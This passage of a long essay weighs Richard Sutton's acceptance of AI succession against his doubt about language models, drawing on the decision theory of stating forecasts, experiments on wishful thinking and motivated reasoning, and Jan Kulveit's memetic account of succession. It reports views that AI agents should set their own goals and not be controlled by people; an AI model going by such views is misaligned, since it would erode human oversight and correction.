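People should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

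Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first premise. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for vaccinating pet monkeys but not for vaccinating children, and the hypothesis "this batch is safe" doesn't specify which of them will get it. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. If the scientist gives both a probability, each can decide according to what is at stake.

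Rudner had expected this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what that probability is, which also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including that it looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confidence beside them. A listener can still take Jeffrey's advice without settling the philosophical dispute. Hearing "10%" when a better estimate would have been 12% usually won't change what someone does, but hearing "never" may lead them to make no preparations at all.

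In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Heather Douglas defended the importance of values using *inductive risk*, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argued that people treat scientists' claims as authoritative, so mistakes can do damage, and that scientists are as responsible as anyone else for damage they could predict. They also take inductive risks long before they report a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, researchers compare dosed animals with undosed ones and set a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference they will attribute to the dose. In a given experiment, a stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. People who test language models face similar decisions, such as whether a model that completes a task in six out of ten attempts counts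 as able to do it. A probability based on such tests already reflects some of these judgments.

But Douglas allows values only an *indirect* role in deciding what to believe. They can help decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, but she agrees with Hempel that they have no place in the argument for what is true. They may directly guide other decisions, such as what to study or which experiments on people to forbid. So an expert who thinks a mistake would be terrible may hesitate to call language models a dead end. But it is motivated reasoning to lower the estimated chance that the models succeed because success would be terrible, or to raise it because success would be wonderful.

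### When "they will not get there" is the right thing to say

Jeffrey set out the rule for rational choice behind examples like the vaccine: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total. The same rule gives a threshold for saying flatly that language models won't reach general intelligence. Let *p* be the probability that they will. If the speaker says they won't and they do, the loss is R, for false reassurance. If the speaker declines to say so, listeners remain on guard, and if the models then fall short, the loss is A, for a false alarm. The other two outcomes carry no loss.

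| | They get there (probability *p*) | They do not (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Say "they will not get there" | R | 0 |
| Decline to say it | 0 | A |

The expected cost of making the statement is *p*R, and the expected cost of declining is (1 − *p*)A. Making it is better when

*p*R < (1 − *p*)A,

which rearranges to

*p* < A / (A + R).

The threshold depends only on how bad false reassurance is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so a speaker can say "they will not get there" whenever success is less likely than failure. If false reassurance is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01.

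Suppose two experts have studied the same evidence and both put *p* at 0.1. One accepts succession and considers the two errors equally bad. The other regards succession as a catastrophe and uses a ratio of 99 to 1. The first will say flatly that language models won't get there, and the second will refuse to say so, even though they agree about the technology. At *p* = 0.1, the right thing to say changes when R is nine times A.

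A listener who knows only that the accepter made the statement can infer that the accepter's *p* is below 0.5. The same statement from the worrier would be far more informative, because it would mean a *p* below 0.01. Warnings, however, are more informative from the accepter. If the worrier warns that language models may get there, this shows only that the worrier's *p* is above 0.01. Listeners therefore need to allow for an expert's attitude as much when interpreting a warning as when interpreting a reassurance.

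An expert's attitude to succession is not enough to determine R and A. Someone who dreads succession but is sure that nothing can prevent it may also think false reassurance does little harm, because a warning would not have helped. Sutton expects succession by some other route even if language models fail, so he may think a mistake about them matters less. He also opposes centralized control of AI based on fear, so he may think false alarms are harmful. Some of these reasons are factual beliefs that someone with no fondness for successors could share.

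When a researcher flatly calls a rival approach a dead end, the statement may also partly report a decision not to spend time on it. Such a decision depends on the value of success as well as its probability. Jeffrey took an example from Plato, in which Socrates wants to keep inquiring although knowledge may be unobtainable. If gaining knowledge is worth 1,000 units and wasted effort loses one, inquiry is worthwhile even when the probability of success is about 0.001. By the same arithmetic, Sutton could sensibly start a laboratory for learning agents, and someone else could sensibly stay at a language-model company, without either thinking their work likely to succeed.

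### What to ask for

Jeffrey compared betting with skating on a frozen lake. People can adjust a bet to fit their confidence that the ice will hold, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". Governments and companies are often like the skater, and must either prepare for powerful language models or not. A forecaster is more like the bettor and can say "10%". Numbers don't remove every value judgment, and Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that science advisers have to make some whenever they communicate their results. An adviser who thinks the probability is 8% and has to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" must think about what the listener will do, while an adviser who says "8%" leaves most of that choice to the listener.

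The probability needs a date, because "language models will not get there" could mean by 2030 or ever, and an expert might give very different odds for each. In the interview with Patel, Sutton called succession inevitable without saying when, and gave no probability that language models would reach general intelligence. His even odds for 2040 cover AI of every kind. He was also less categorical than the headline, calling it an "interesting question" whether language models would run out of data and lose to systems that learn from experience. He said he expected such systems and thought they could perform much better.

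The forecast also needs an operational definition, a procedure that others could use to check whether it came true. *playing taboo with intelligence* recommends dropping the disputed word and naming the ability instead. The definition of a language model matters just as much. Patel expects developers to add learning from experience to language models. If that works, he could credit language models with the success, while Sutton could credit learning from experience.

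A usable question would be, "What is the probability that, by the end of 2035, a system that began as a text predictor will be able to start an unfamiliar office job and, after three months, do it as well as a typical new employee, without an engineer retraining it for that job?" An expert who objects that this isn't real intelligence can propose a different test and give a probability for each test.

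## What experiments show about wishes and forecasts

An expert who gives the probability of something happening by a certain date, instead of saying "never", leaves less room for values to affect the forecast, but the number may still reflect what the expert hopes will happen. Psychologists have tested whether hopes influence predictions since the 1950s, mostly with card games and sports, and have found the effect less consistently than the popular idea of wishful thinking suggests.

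Many of these experiments build on Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She counted any wish or preference about the outcome of reasoning as a motive. She argued that people can't adopt a conclusion just because they want it. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't find one, they give the conclusion up. The wish influences which memories come to mind during this search and which rules of inference they apply. They don't notice this influence, so they feel objective, although a different wish might have led them to different reasons.

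In an experiment by Kunda and William Klein, participants saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected to be his partner in a trivia game, and others expected to play against him. His future opponents rated his ability lower than his future partners did, though still above average. They also thought that the average student was better at the task and that luck mattered more. This suggests that people who want to discount an impressive performance can do so without denying that it happened.

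### Guesses and probabilities

Desirability bias is narrower than motivated reasoning because it concerns only expectations about the future. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviews the evidence for it and defines it as a causal effect, in which wanting an outcome makes a person expect it more. Unjustified optimism isn't enough to show this effect, since an optimist may simply be misinformed. A correlation between hopes and expectations isn't enough either. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But what voters knew about the candidates could have shaped both their hopes and their predictions, and some may have come to prefer the man they thought would win.

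The review therefore included only studies in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no control over it. A thorough search found just 17 reports. Most used games of chance, following a 1951 experiment in which children predicted whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. When a tenth of the cards were pictures, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. Adults showed a much smaller difference.

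Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of the later studies:

| What participants judged | Form of the answer | Average effect of desirability | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Prediction of what would happen | Odds 2.26 times as high | 841 |
| Games of chance | Probability or confidence | 0.01 standard deviations | 286 |
| Contests such as darts and trivia | Probability | 0.20 standard deviations | 409 |

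In games of chance, then, wishes clearly affected people's predictions but had almost no effect on the probabilities they gave. One likely reason is that people who know that half the cards are marked can answer "50%" when asked for a probability. If they have to predict whether the next card will be marked, that proportion favors neither answer, so they may choose the one they would like. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, call this biased guessing, since people can be realistic about the odds and still guess the outcome they want.

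This is another reason to ask an expert for a probability. A flat "they will not get there" is a yes-or-no prediction, and wishes affected those more than they affected probabilities. But the probability of general intelligence can't be calculated the way the odds of a card draw can, by counting the cards. The contests are a closer comparison because participants had to estimate the odds themselves, and wishes had a small but real effect on those probabilities on average.

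The effect was also inconsistent in realistic settings, where only four of the seven experiments found it. In one of the others, by Krizan and Windschitl themselves, participants could earn more money if a teammate won a trivia contest. They were too optimistic about the teammate's chances in easy categories such as fast-food chains and too pessimistic in hard ones such as baroque music, so people can strongly want an outcome and still be pessimistic about it.

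Krizan and Windschitl suspect that forecasts are less vulnerable to wishes than many other judgments, because forecasters know the outcome may prove them wrong and don't want to be disappointed. If so, this protection is weaker for a forecast about 2040 than for one about next week.

### Strong wishes and repeated feedback

The prizes in these experiments were often worth only a few dollars. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) doubted that such prizes make people wish as strongly as they do about their health or marriages. They instead studied fans of American professional football, who care a great deal about results and find out every week whether their predictions were right. Before each week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and margin of every game and could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy. The researchers analyzed responses from the 386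 fans who completed at least 14 weekly surveys.

On average, the fans' favorite teams won half their games, but the fans predicted a win for their own team about 69% of the time. Part of that gap could come from the teams' quality or the fans' familiarity with them. But after Massey and colleagues allowed for both, and for the bookmakers' odds, fans were still 16 percentage points more likely to predict that a team would win if it was their favorite. The bias was largest in games that the bookmakers considered close. When a team had an even chance, its fans predicted a win about 70% of the time.

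The fans got better at telling which games their own teams would win and which they would lose, but they were as biased after four months as after four weeks. This is roughly what Kunda's account would predict, since knowing more about a team also gives a fan more reasons to expect a win.

The study can't establish cause as firmly as an experiment, because nobody assigned the fans their teams at random. Massey and colleagues partly made up for this by asking half the fans each week how much they wanted their team to win. Fans were more likely to predict a win in weeks when they wanted one more. Lasting differences between the fans of different teams can't explain this pattern. But fans answered after making their predictions, so expecting a win may have made some of them want it more. Some may also have predicted wins out of loyalty without believing their predictions. The researchers thought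 loyalty was unlikely to explain all their results, partly because fans also showed the bias toward teams they merely liked.

### Liking a technology

Feelings can also affect how dangerous or useful a technology seems. People who think a technology is very beneficial usually think it is safe as well. In reality, risk and benefit should, if anything, go together, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. To explain this mismatch, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people base both judgments on an overall good or bad feeling about the technology. They called this shortcut the *affect heuristic*, "affect" being psychologists' word for feeling.

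In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, from bicycles to pesticides. Some had about five seconds for each rating, so they presumably relied more on feeling. For a typical item, the correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the unhurried one. In the second experiment, more than 200 American students read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. After reading that nuclear power has a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't describe any benefits.

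Results varied a lot around these averages. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only about half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Most of the original results replicated. For example, people who read that a technology was risky thought it less beneficial, and people who read that it was beneficial thought it less risky. But reading that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. The replication also did not establish that feeling connects the two judgments, and Efendic and colleagues say that a process based more on reasoning could produce the same results. A reader might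 infer, for instance, that a safe plant is also well run and produces plenty of electricity.

None of these participants was asked to forecast whether a technology would work. The affect heuristic therefore applies more directly to an expert's belief that AI succession will be harmless than to a belief that language models are a dead end.

### How prior beliefs can look like wishes

People who disagree usually differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s argued this undermined all the research that claimed to show motivated reasoning. They said participants might have drawn flattering conclusions just because those conclusions seemed more plausible to them. Druckman and McGrath (2019) and Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) made much the same objection to newer studies, arguing that different prior beliefs can produce the same data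 as motivated reasoning.

A made-up example shows how strong the objection is. Suppose two researchers read a study that concludes that language models can't learn a certain skill. Neither cares whether the models can learn it. Both think a study like this has a 70% chance of being sound, in which case it gives the right answer, and a 30% chance of being flawed, in which case its answer is no better than a coin toss. Before reading it, the first researcher was 90% sure the models could learn the skill, and the second was 90% sure they couldn't.

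The probability that the study is flawed, given its conclusion, is

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7 × (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the reader's earlier probability that the models can learn the skill, and 0.15 is the chance that the study is flawed and happens to conclude that they can't. For the first researcher this comes to 68%, and for the second to 19%. So the first will probably go looking for errors in the methods, and the second will see little need. An observer might accuse the first researcher of wishful thinking, but both have followed the rules of probability exactly.

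The same problem affects a well-known 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Each side criticized the methods of the study it disagreed with and ended up more extreme than before. In the made-up example, two equally good studies with opposite conclusions would cancel out and leave both researchers where they started, so the growing disagreement is harder to explain by prior beliefs alone. Still, Kunda accepted that participants may have rejected one study because it seemed implausible to them rather than because they wanted it to be wrong.

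Researchers can avoid this objection by giving people a wish without giving them any information. Klein and Kunda randomly assigned participants to play with or against the successful man, which told them nothing about his ability. In another study, Kunda asked people to read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. If this were because heavy consumers knew more about caffeine or trusted it more, heavy-consuming men should have doubted the article too, but they didn't. The women's doubts also appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. Kunda couldn't assign people a sex or a caffeine habit, but the design still makes prior belief a much less likely explanation.

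Experiments therefore still provide evidence for motivated reasoning, though that evidence comes from a limited number of well-designed studies. Many everyday examples, such as an expert who examines unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones, are poor evidence for it.

### Whether experts are exempt

Few of these participants were experts on what they were judging, and experts might be more careful. But Dan Kahan, who studies how people's loyalties affect their beliefs about science, says in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that some researchers have found motivated reasoning even among expert scientists. These scientists at least sometimes evaluate evidence in ways that support conclusions they find exciting. Kahan adds that seeing the bias only in people who disagree with us may itself be motivated reasoning. Krizan and Windschitl mention a study in which professional investment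 managers tended to expect what they preferred, though that was only a correlation.

Experts usually want to be right, which should help them resist bias. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist best known for studying political forecasters, in which people reasoned more carefully when they expected to justify their opinions to others. But this worked only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. An expert who has to defend a forecast in public after years of holding it may benefit much less. Kunda also suspected that wanting to be accurate could strengthen a bias in people who also want a particular answer, because they would put more effort into justifying that answer. As of 1990, nobody had seriously tested this.

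Knowledge helps most when experts find out quickly whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied earlier research on expertise to forecasts of human-level AI and concluded that almost everything about the task favors poor performance. The arrival of human-level AI is a one-off event, and most forecasters never get feedback. Even feedback may not be enough, because people can defend failed predictions by convincing themselves that they were almost right (Tetlock 1998, cited by Massey and colleagues). Drawing on Tetlock's later book on political experts, Armstrong and Sotala advise giving more weight to forecasters who stay close to the empirical evidence and are less rigid about their theories.

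### Predictions of AI within a lifetime

Researchers have directly checked AI forecasts for the influence of one wish, the wish not to die. Pattie Maes of MIT collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn 70. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, later proposed that people predict an exciting technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. This "Maes–Garreau law" is named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. However, AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept Maes's data.

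Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a database of AI predictions made since 1950. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions of human-level AI, and 12 of these (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier analysis, had found 6 out of 37 (16%). If predictors spread their dates evenly over the sixty years centered on their expected deaths, about 17% of predictions would fall in that ten-year window by chance, which is close to both results.

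AI Impacts used a different method on an edited version of the database, measuring the correlation between a person's age and the number of years they predicted until AI. If people expected AI at the end of their own lives, the correlation would be strongly negative, because older people would predict far fewer years than younger people. It was −0.017, which is practically zero.

Both tests are evidence against the lifetime law for human-level AI, but they provide little evidence about other wishes. AI Impacts points out that copying a mind into a computer might directly save someone from death, while human-level AI would not obviously do so. A researcher may also have wishes unrelated to survival, such as wanting a rival method to fail.

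Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that forecasters always predict AI about twenty years away. A forecaster who picks such a date can make current work seem important without much danger of being proved wrong before retirement. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years in the future, and that non-experts' predictions looked almost identical. But Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had probably misread a column in the spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so the comparison between experts and non-experts was meaningless.

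Armstrong then grouped the predictions by profession, although each group was small. AGI researchers placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. Perhaps wanting their work to succeed soon influences AGI researchers' forecasts, but people who already expect AGI soon also have more reason to enter the field, and either explanation would fit these numbers.

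AI Impacts suggests also testing whether people who think human-level AI will be good for society expect it sooner. This would cover wishes beyond the wish to avoid death. A positive result would still be only a correlation, like the 1932 election figures.

Some newer forecasts about AI can already be checked. *2025 in ai predictions*, one of a yearly series of informal reviews on the forum LessWrong, found that predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated how fast AI would advance. But without a record of what the forecasters wanted, this doesn't show whether their wishes biased them, since people who hoped for rapid progress and people who feared it could both have made the same mistake.

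### Finding a bias in one person

All the experiments compare groups, so they don't show which individuals were biased. If people who expect to compete against a man rate his ability lower than people who expect to be his partners, their wishes have affected the average rating, but any one opponent might have given the same rating anyway. A charge of bias against a named expert therefore needs evidence about that person. The expert's own testimony is of little use because, by Kunda's account, biased reasoners feel objective, so an expert would probably deny bias sincerely in either case.

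Better evidence would consist of many forecasts by the same person on similar questions, with a record of what the person wanted each time and a neutral estimate for comparison, such as the bookmakers' odds in the football study. Suppose an expert is as biased as the average fan, and predicts the outcome they want 66% of the time when its real chance is 50%. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 75 of the expert's forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias. With 16 games a season, as in 2008, even a fan who predicted every game their team played would need almost five seasons to make that many. AI experts rarely make 75 clear forecasts about anything, and there is no accepted neutral estimate of when general intelligence will arrive.

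Sutton's old guess that a computer would become Go champion in 2025 was many years too late. AlphaGo's success was partly a success for reinforcement learning, so he had underestimated his own field. We would expect a simple wish for his field to win to have made his guess too early, but a single forecast can't establish much.

Another approach would be to find a case where a person's wishes changed but their information didn't. For example, an expert might inherit shares in a language-model company. If the expert had written down probabilities before the inheritance and raised them soon afterward, without any relevant news, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning. In practice, wishes and information usually change together. A researcher who leaves a company loses a financial interest in its success but also loses access to its unpublished results, and may have left because they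 changed their mind about the technology.

Critics could also look for a double standard by asking an expert to judge the methods of several studies before seeing the results. An expert who approved a test of language models in advance, and found fault with it only after the models passed, would need to explain the change. But a surprising result is a legitimate reason to check a study again, as the made-up researchers showed. Critics would also need evidence that the expert did not check equally surprising results when they were welcome, and few experts have left a record detailed enough to show this.

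Bias is also harder to detect in the forecasts of someone building a competing system, because wanting an outcome can lead them to work harder for it, which can make it more likely. Krizan and Windschitl excluded outcomes that participants could influence for this reason. If such a researcher's hopes and forecasts rose together, an outsider would still have to work out how much of the rise in the forecasts the extra effort justified.

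## What could link acceptance of succession to doubt about language models

Sutton has made too few checkable forecasts for anyone to measure his bias the way psychologists measured that of football fans. But some possible explanations for why he accepts succession and doubts language models imply that people who accept succession will expect more of language models, while others imply that they will expect less. The explanations also differ on which view he should have formed first. His public statements are enough to test some of these predictions, though they can't show what he privately wants.

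### Wanting succession to come soon

Wishful thinking is the simplest explanation, but it should make Sutton more confident in language models, and he doubts them. Someone who looks forward to succession might expect it too soon, much as the fans overestimated their teams. AI companies now put most of their effort into language models, so these look like the quickest route to superintelligence, and someone eager for succession would likely want to believe in them.

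Sutton doesn't seem to have moved his dates earlier either. His old slides gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. In July 2026, when he could have cited ChatGPT to justify an earlier date, he gave even odds that people would understand intelligence by 2040.

If hope can lower a forecast as easily as raise it, no forecast could count against this explanation. That is a problem for a defender who answers that Sutton hopes for succession so strongly that he expects little in order to avoid disappointment, although people sometimes do that.

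More plausibly, Sutton may want succession to come through learning agents in particular, and so overestimate those agents. He told Sequoia Capital that his most ambitious aim, a mind that keeps training itself and stays coherent, is "within reach". His co-founder Javed thought that a system with a trillion parameters might run on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, in five to ten years. Sutton supported this by assuming that computers double in efficiency every 18 months. At that rate, efficiency rises about 100-fold in ten years and 10-fold in five, so the system would have to run on about 2,000 watts today to reach 20 watts in ten years, or about 200 to reach it in five. Javed thinks the right algorithm could already run it on less than 2,000 watts. This may be too hopeful, but company founders often are, and a founder who dreaded succession could have done the same arithmetic.

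### Caring who the successors are

A person can accept succession by some kinds of AI and not others. Someone who wants humanity's successors to be curious, independent minds may see language models as mimics and be disappointed. That disappointment could lower their estimate of what the models can do, just as people who dislike a technology tend to rate its benefits lower. This explanation predicts that such a person will doubt language models but have confidence in systems they find more appealing, as Sutton does.

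Sutton's writing gives this idea some support, because the qualities he admires in a successor are close to those he demands of any good AI system. In November 2001, he complained that AI had "gone astray" by neglecting its essential objective, which was to make AI systems responsible for their own decisions and organization. He was making an engineering point, that programmers should stop doing a system's thinking for it, but this is still a small handover of control from people to a machine. Twenty-two years later, in the Toronto session that Rifat described, he argued that some AI agents should be free to set their own goals, and that it was arrogant to presume human goals were the best ones. Someone who values the autonomy of machines this consistently might well find a language model disappointing as a successor.

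On the other hand, Sutton (2001) made the same objection to databases that people had filled by hand, arguing that an AI has to be able to verify what it knows. Nobody was proposing that a database should succeed humanity, so he didn't need a view about succession to object to systems that can't check their own knowledge.

He also praises language models more than we would expect if they repelled him. He told Patel that their skill with language had surprised him, and that he found it "gratifying" because simple, general methods had won. He complained to Sequoia Capital that people don't just celebrate this progress on part of the problem, and that it "has to pretend to be all of AI". A strong distaste for mimics would presumably have spoiled his pleasure, but a mild one might not have, and it could still affect his judgment in close cases, such as whether a model that solves Olympiad problems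 has learned to generalize.

Preferences about minds can also lead people to overestimate language models. Someone who hopes that our successors will carry on human culture may overrate language models because they like that the models learned from human writing. Someone who fears succession may find language models so alien that stories about their cunning seem believable.

### When a mistake seems cheap

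A person who thinks that little depends on a forecast may check it less carefully. This differs from setting a low standard of proof for speaking out, which an expert can do even after studying the evidence thoroughly. But less careful checking would leave excessive enthusiasm uncorrected as well as excessive doubt, so something else has to explain why the person leaned toward doubt in the first place.

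Sutton seems to think some mistakes about AI would do little harm. According to the Shanghai government, he told the conference in Shanghai that fear of AI is exaggerated. He also expects succession whether or not language models bring it about. If they did better than he expects, he would be wrong about them, but by his own standards humanity would not lose much.

But he doesn't think everything will go well regardless. He warns in his slides that people who make superintelligent slaves will have "super-intelligent adversaries", and that slavery "can backfire and fail spectacularly". He also told Patel that future AIs will have to worry about what he called corruption. A digital mind that copies in knowledge from elsewhere might also take in viruses or hidden goals, which could change or destroy it. If language models reached superintelligence much sooner than he expects, people would have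 less time to prepare for such problems, so by his own account, being wrong about language models could matter.

It would also hurt him personally, since he has staked his career on a different approach. People with that much at stake may check a view more carefully, or just defend it harder. He has been giving probabilities for human-level AI for at least a decade but attaches none to his doubt about language models, which looks a little careless, though his interviewers don't seem to have asked for one.

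People who dread succession may be biased in the opposite direction. They have good reason to examine reassuring claims about language models closely, but they may accept alarming ones too easily because a false alarm seems to do little harm.

### When succession seems far away

The forecast could also influence the attitude. Someone who thinks today's AI will not lead to superintelligence can be relaxed about succession, as most of us are about the death of the sun. If this is why doubters accept succession, their acceptance should weaken as succession gets closer.

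Sutton's doubt about today's language models came too late to have made him accept succession, but a general belief that human-level AI was far off could have. At the time of the slides, his median date for it was about 25 years away. By 2026 that date was 14 years away, and he still urged people to embrace succession in his IPAM lecture abstract. Fourteen years may still feel comfortably distant, so his continued support is only weak evidence against this explanation.

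His own efforts are better evidence. He told his audience in the slides that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving within their lifetimes, and that they should consider this in their career plans. He has since founded a company to build it. He would be unlikely to do that if he were calm only because the technology was remote.

His doubt may still explain why language models in particular don't worry him. Someone who thinks these systems have about a quarter of what intelligence requires may be less alarmed by their progress than someone who thinks they are nearly superintelligent. But that would be a belief shaping a feeling, which is no reason to distrust the belief.

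### Kulveit's account of the builders

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a more elaborate explanation of why people come to accept succession. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, sets aside whether the view is true and asks why it might spread. ("Memetics" treats ideas as things that copy themselves from mind to mind and evolve.) His account has five steps:

1. Most people who build advanced AI know the basic argument for danger, that minds far more powerful than ours would be hard to keep under control and might not share our values.
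2. They build it anyway. Almost everyone wants to be the hero of their own story, so this causes cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash.
3. Other thoughts make it worse. Builders may feel sad that humans will become obsolete, dread a catastrophe or worry about ending up on the wrong side of history, and all this clashes with a lifelong assumption that progress is good.
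4. People constantly combine, alter and repeat ideas. The ones that relieve the discomfort spread, true or not, without anybody planning it.
5. An idea that tells builders they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good should therefore do well. Acceptance of succession can tell them all of that.

Kulveit thinks acceptance of AI succession draws on existing attitudes and ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the widening of moral concern to new groups and the belief that history has a direction. He thinks it also draws on the idea that AIs are our children, for which he quotes Sutton: "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled".

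The discomfort should be worst for people who work close to AGI and think it is near. At a company that builds language models, these people expect the most from language models. Kulveit's account therefore predicts that people who accept succession will usually have high expectations of language models. The account only partly fits Sutton. He builds AI and expects it to surpass us, so he could feel the discomfort, but he accepted succession when his median date for human-level AI was decades away and the discomfort should have been weaker. The account also doesn't explain why he doubts language models.

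It may even predict that acceptance and doubt will rarely occur together. Kulveit calls acceptance a less common way to relieve the discomfort than telling oneself that the risk is small, or that it is better for good people to build AGI first. Doubt can also relieve it, since a researcher who thinks language models will never amount to much has little to feel guilty about. Someone who has already found relief in doubt has less need of acceptance. Kulveit mentions doubt as something that *opponents* of succession use, and he considers "AI capability denialism" a weak defense of humanity because it will not hold up as AI improves.

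#### The same analysis applied to AI safety

In the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that one could write a very similar post about AI safety. He also thought it was bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate posts on how systems of ideas spread, what is wrong with accepting succession, and why that view in particular spreads.

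Other readers suggested arguments for the matching post. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that believing in AI catastrophe is appealing partly because it feels like having a secret, momentous insight. Another wondered whether a very high estimate of the chance of doom might be the comfortable belief, since further bad news hardly hurts people who already expect the worst, and their own failures no longer decide the fate of the world.

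Kulveit conceded much of this. He replied that he had overlapping concerns about how ideas of AI doom spread, and had notes on the subject but nothing close to a draft. He had thought the topic less neglected because others had already written good posts about it for the same readers. He defended using a case study, because readers given only the abstract explanation can't see the point of it, but agreed that he could have used several.

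The commenter who brought up Cowen also argued that explanations of this kind, used freely, would undermine almost every belief. Kulveit answered that relief from discomfort is only one reason ideas spread, and that many spread because they are useful or make good predictions. He thought acceptance of succession needed a special explanation because it has no such practical use and almost no philosophers endorse the versions he describes. He added that questions about ultimate value are so hard that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position.

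That last reply depends on acceptance of succession being poorly supported, a question Kulveit had set aside. The account may explain to readers who already think so why people hold the view anyway, but it gives other readers no independent reason to reject it. The account is also hard to test on one person. A commenter suggested that many who accept succession never felt fear or sadness. Sutton shows little sign of either, but someone whose discomfort had been relieved would look the same.

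Ngo's objection also applies to forecasts. People who have devoted their careers to preventing an AI takeover also have a motive to believe that language models are close to superintelligence, because that would make their work more urgent. A motive alone is not enough reason to dismiss their forecasts or Sutton's.

### A research program older than language models

On the common-cause explanation, Sutton might doubt language models even if he had never thought about succession. He joined Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts in the early 1980s, according to the Wikipedia article *Richard S. Sutton*, and has studied how a system can learn from the results of its own actions ever since. A person with that background could easily conclude that a system which stops learning on release is missing something essential.

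But his research did not automatically lead to doubt. The slides describe several fields in which researchers wrongly thought human ideas were the key. In language processing, the key was statistical learning and big data. In image recognition, it was "big data sets, many parameters, and long training", which also describes large language models. Sutton's famous 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", argues more generally that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Patel told him that people have used the essay to justify making language models ever larger.

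So Sutton could have claimed language models as a success for his side, and to some extent he does, but he stresses that their data comes from people. That is less surprising given the plan at the end of the slides, which calls for robots that learn to understand the world entirely by predicting and controlling their own sensations and movements. A researcher with that plan would see text written by others as the wrong thing to learn from, however much of it there was.

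A long research program can bias a person as well as inform them. Sutton told Patel that he was "always hoping or rooting for the simple basic principles", a wish about methods rather than the future of humanity. In the interview that 金 recorded in Shanghai in July 2026, he looked back on the previous eight years with some disappointment. He said that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero had shown how much a system could learn from its own simulated experience, and then the industry got caught up in human data. He was describing a defeat, perhaps a temporary one, for the approach he favored, and people tend to judge harshly an approach that has beaten their own.

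He kept doing research even when he had cancer and thought he was dying, around the time he moved to Alberta. When he recalled this for Sequoia Capital, he quoted a saying that people do things out of either habit or vanity, and thought his own reason was probably habit. Researchers who have spent ten years enlarging language models have had less time to form such a habit, but they too would find it painful to learn that they had backed the wrong method.

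### A habit of dissent

For a quarter of a century, Sutton has been telling his field that it is on the wrong path. In 2001 he said it had "gone astray". In the slides, he reported that some outsiders thought mainstream AI had lost sight of its more ambitious goals, and he called this an insult, "all the more so for being largely true". By August 2025, AI had become a huge industry and had largely "lost its way", according to the abstract of a talk in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). In 2026 he told Sequoia Capital, "I'm not weird. The field is weird."

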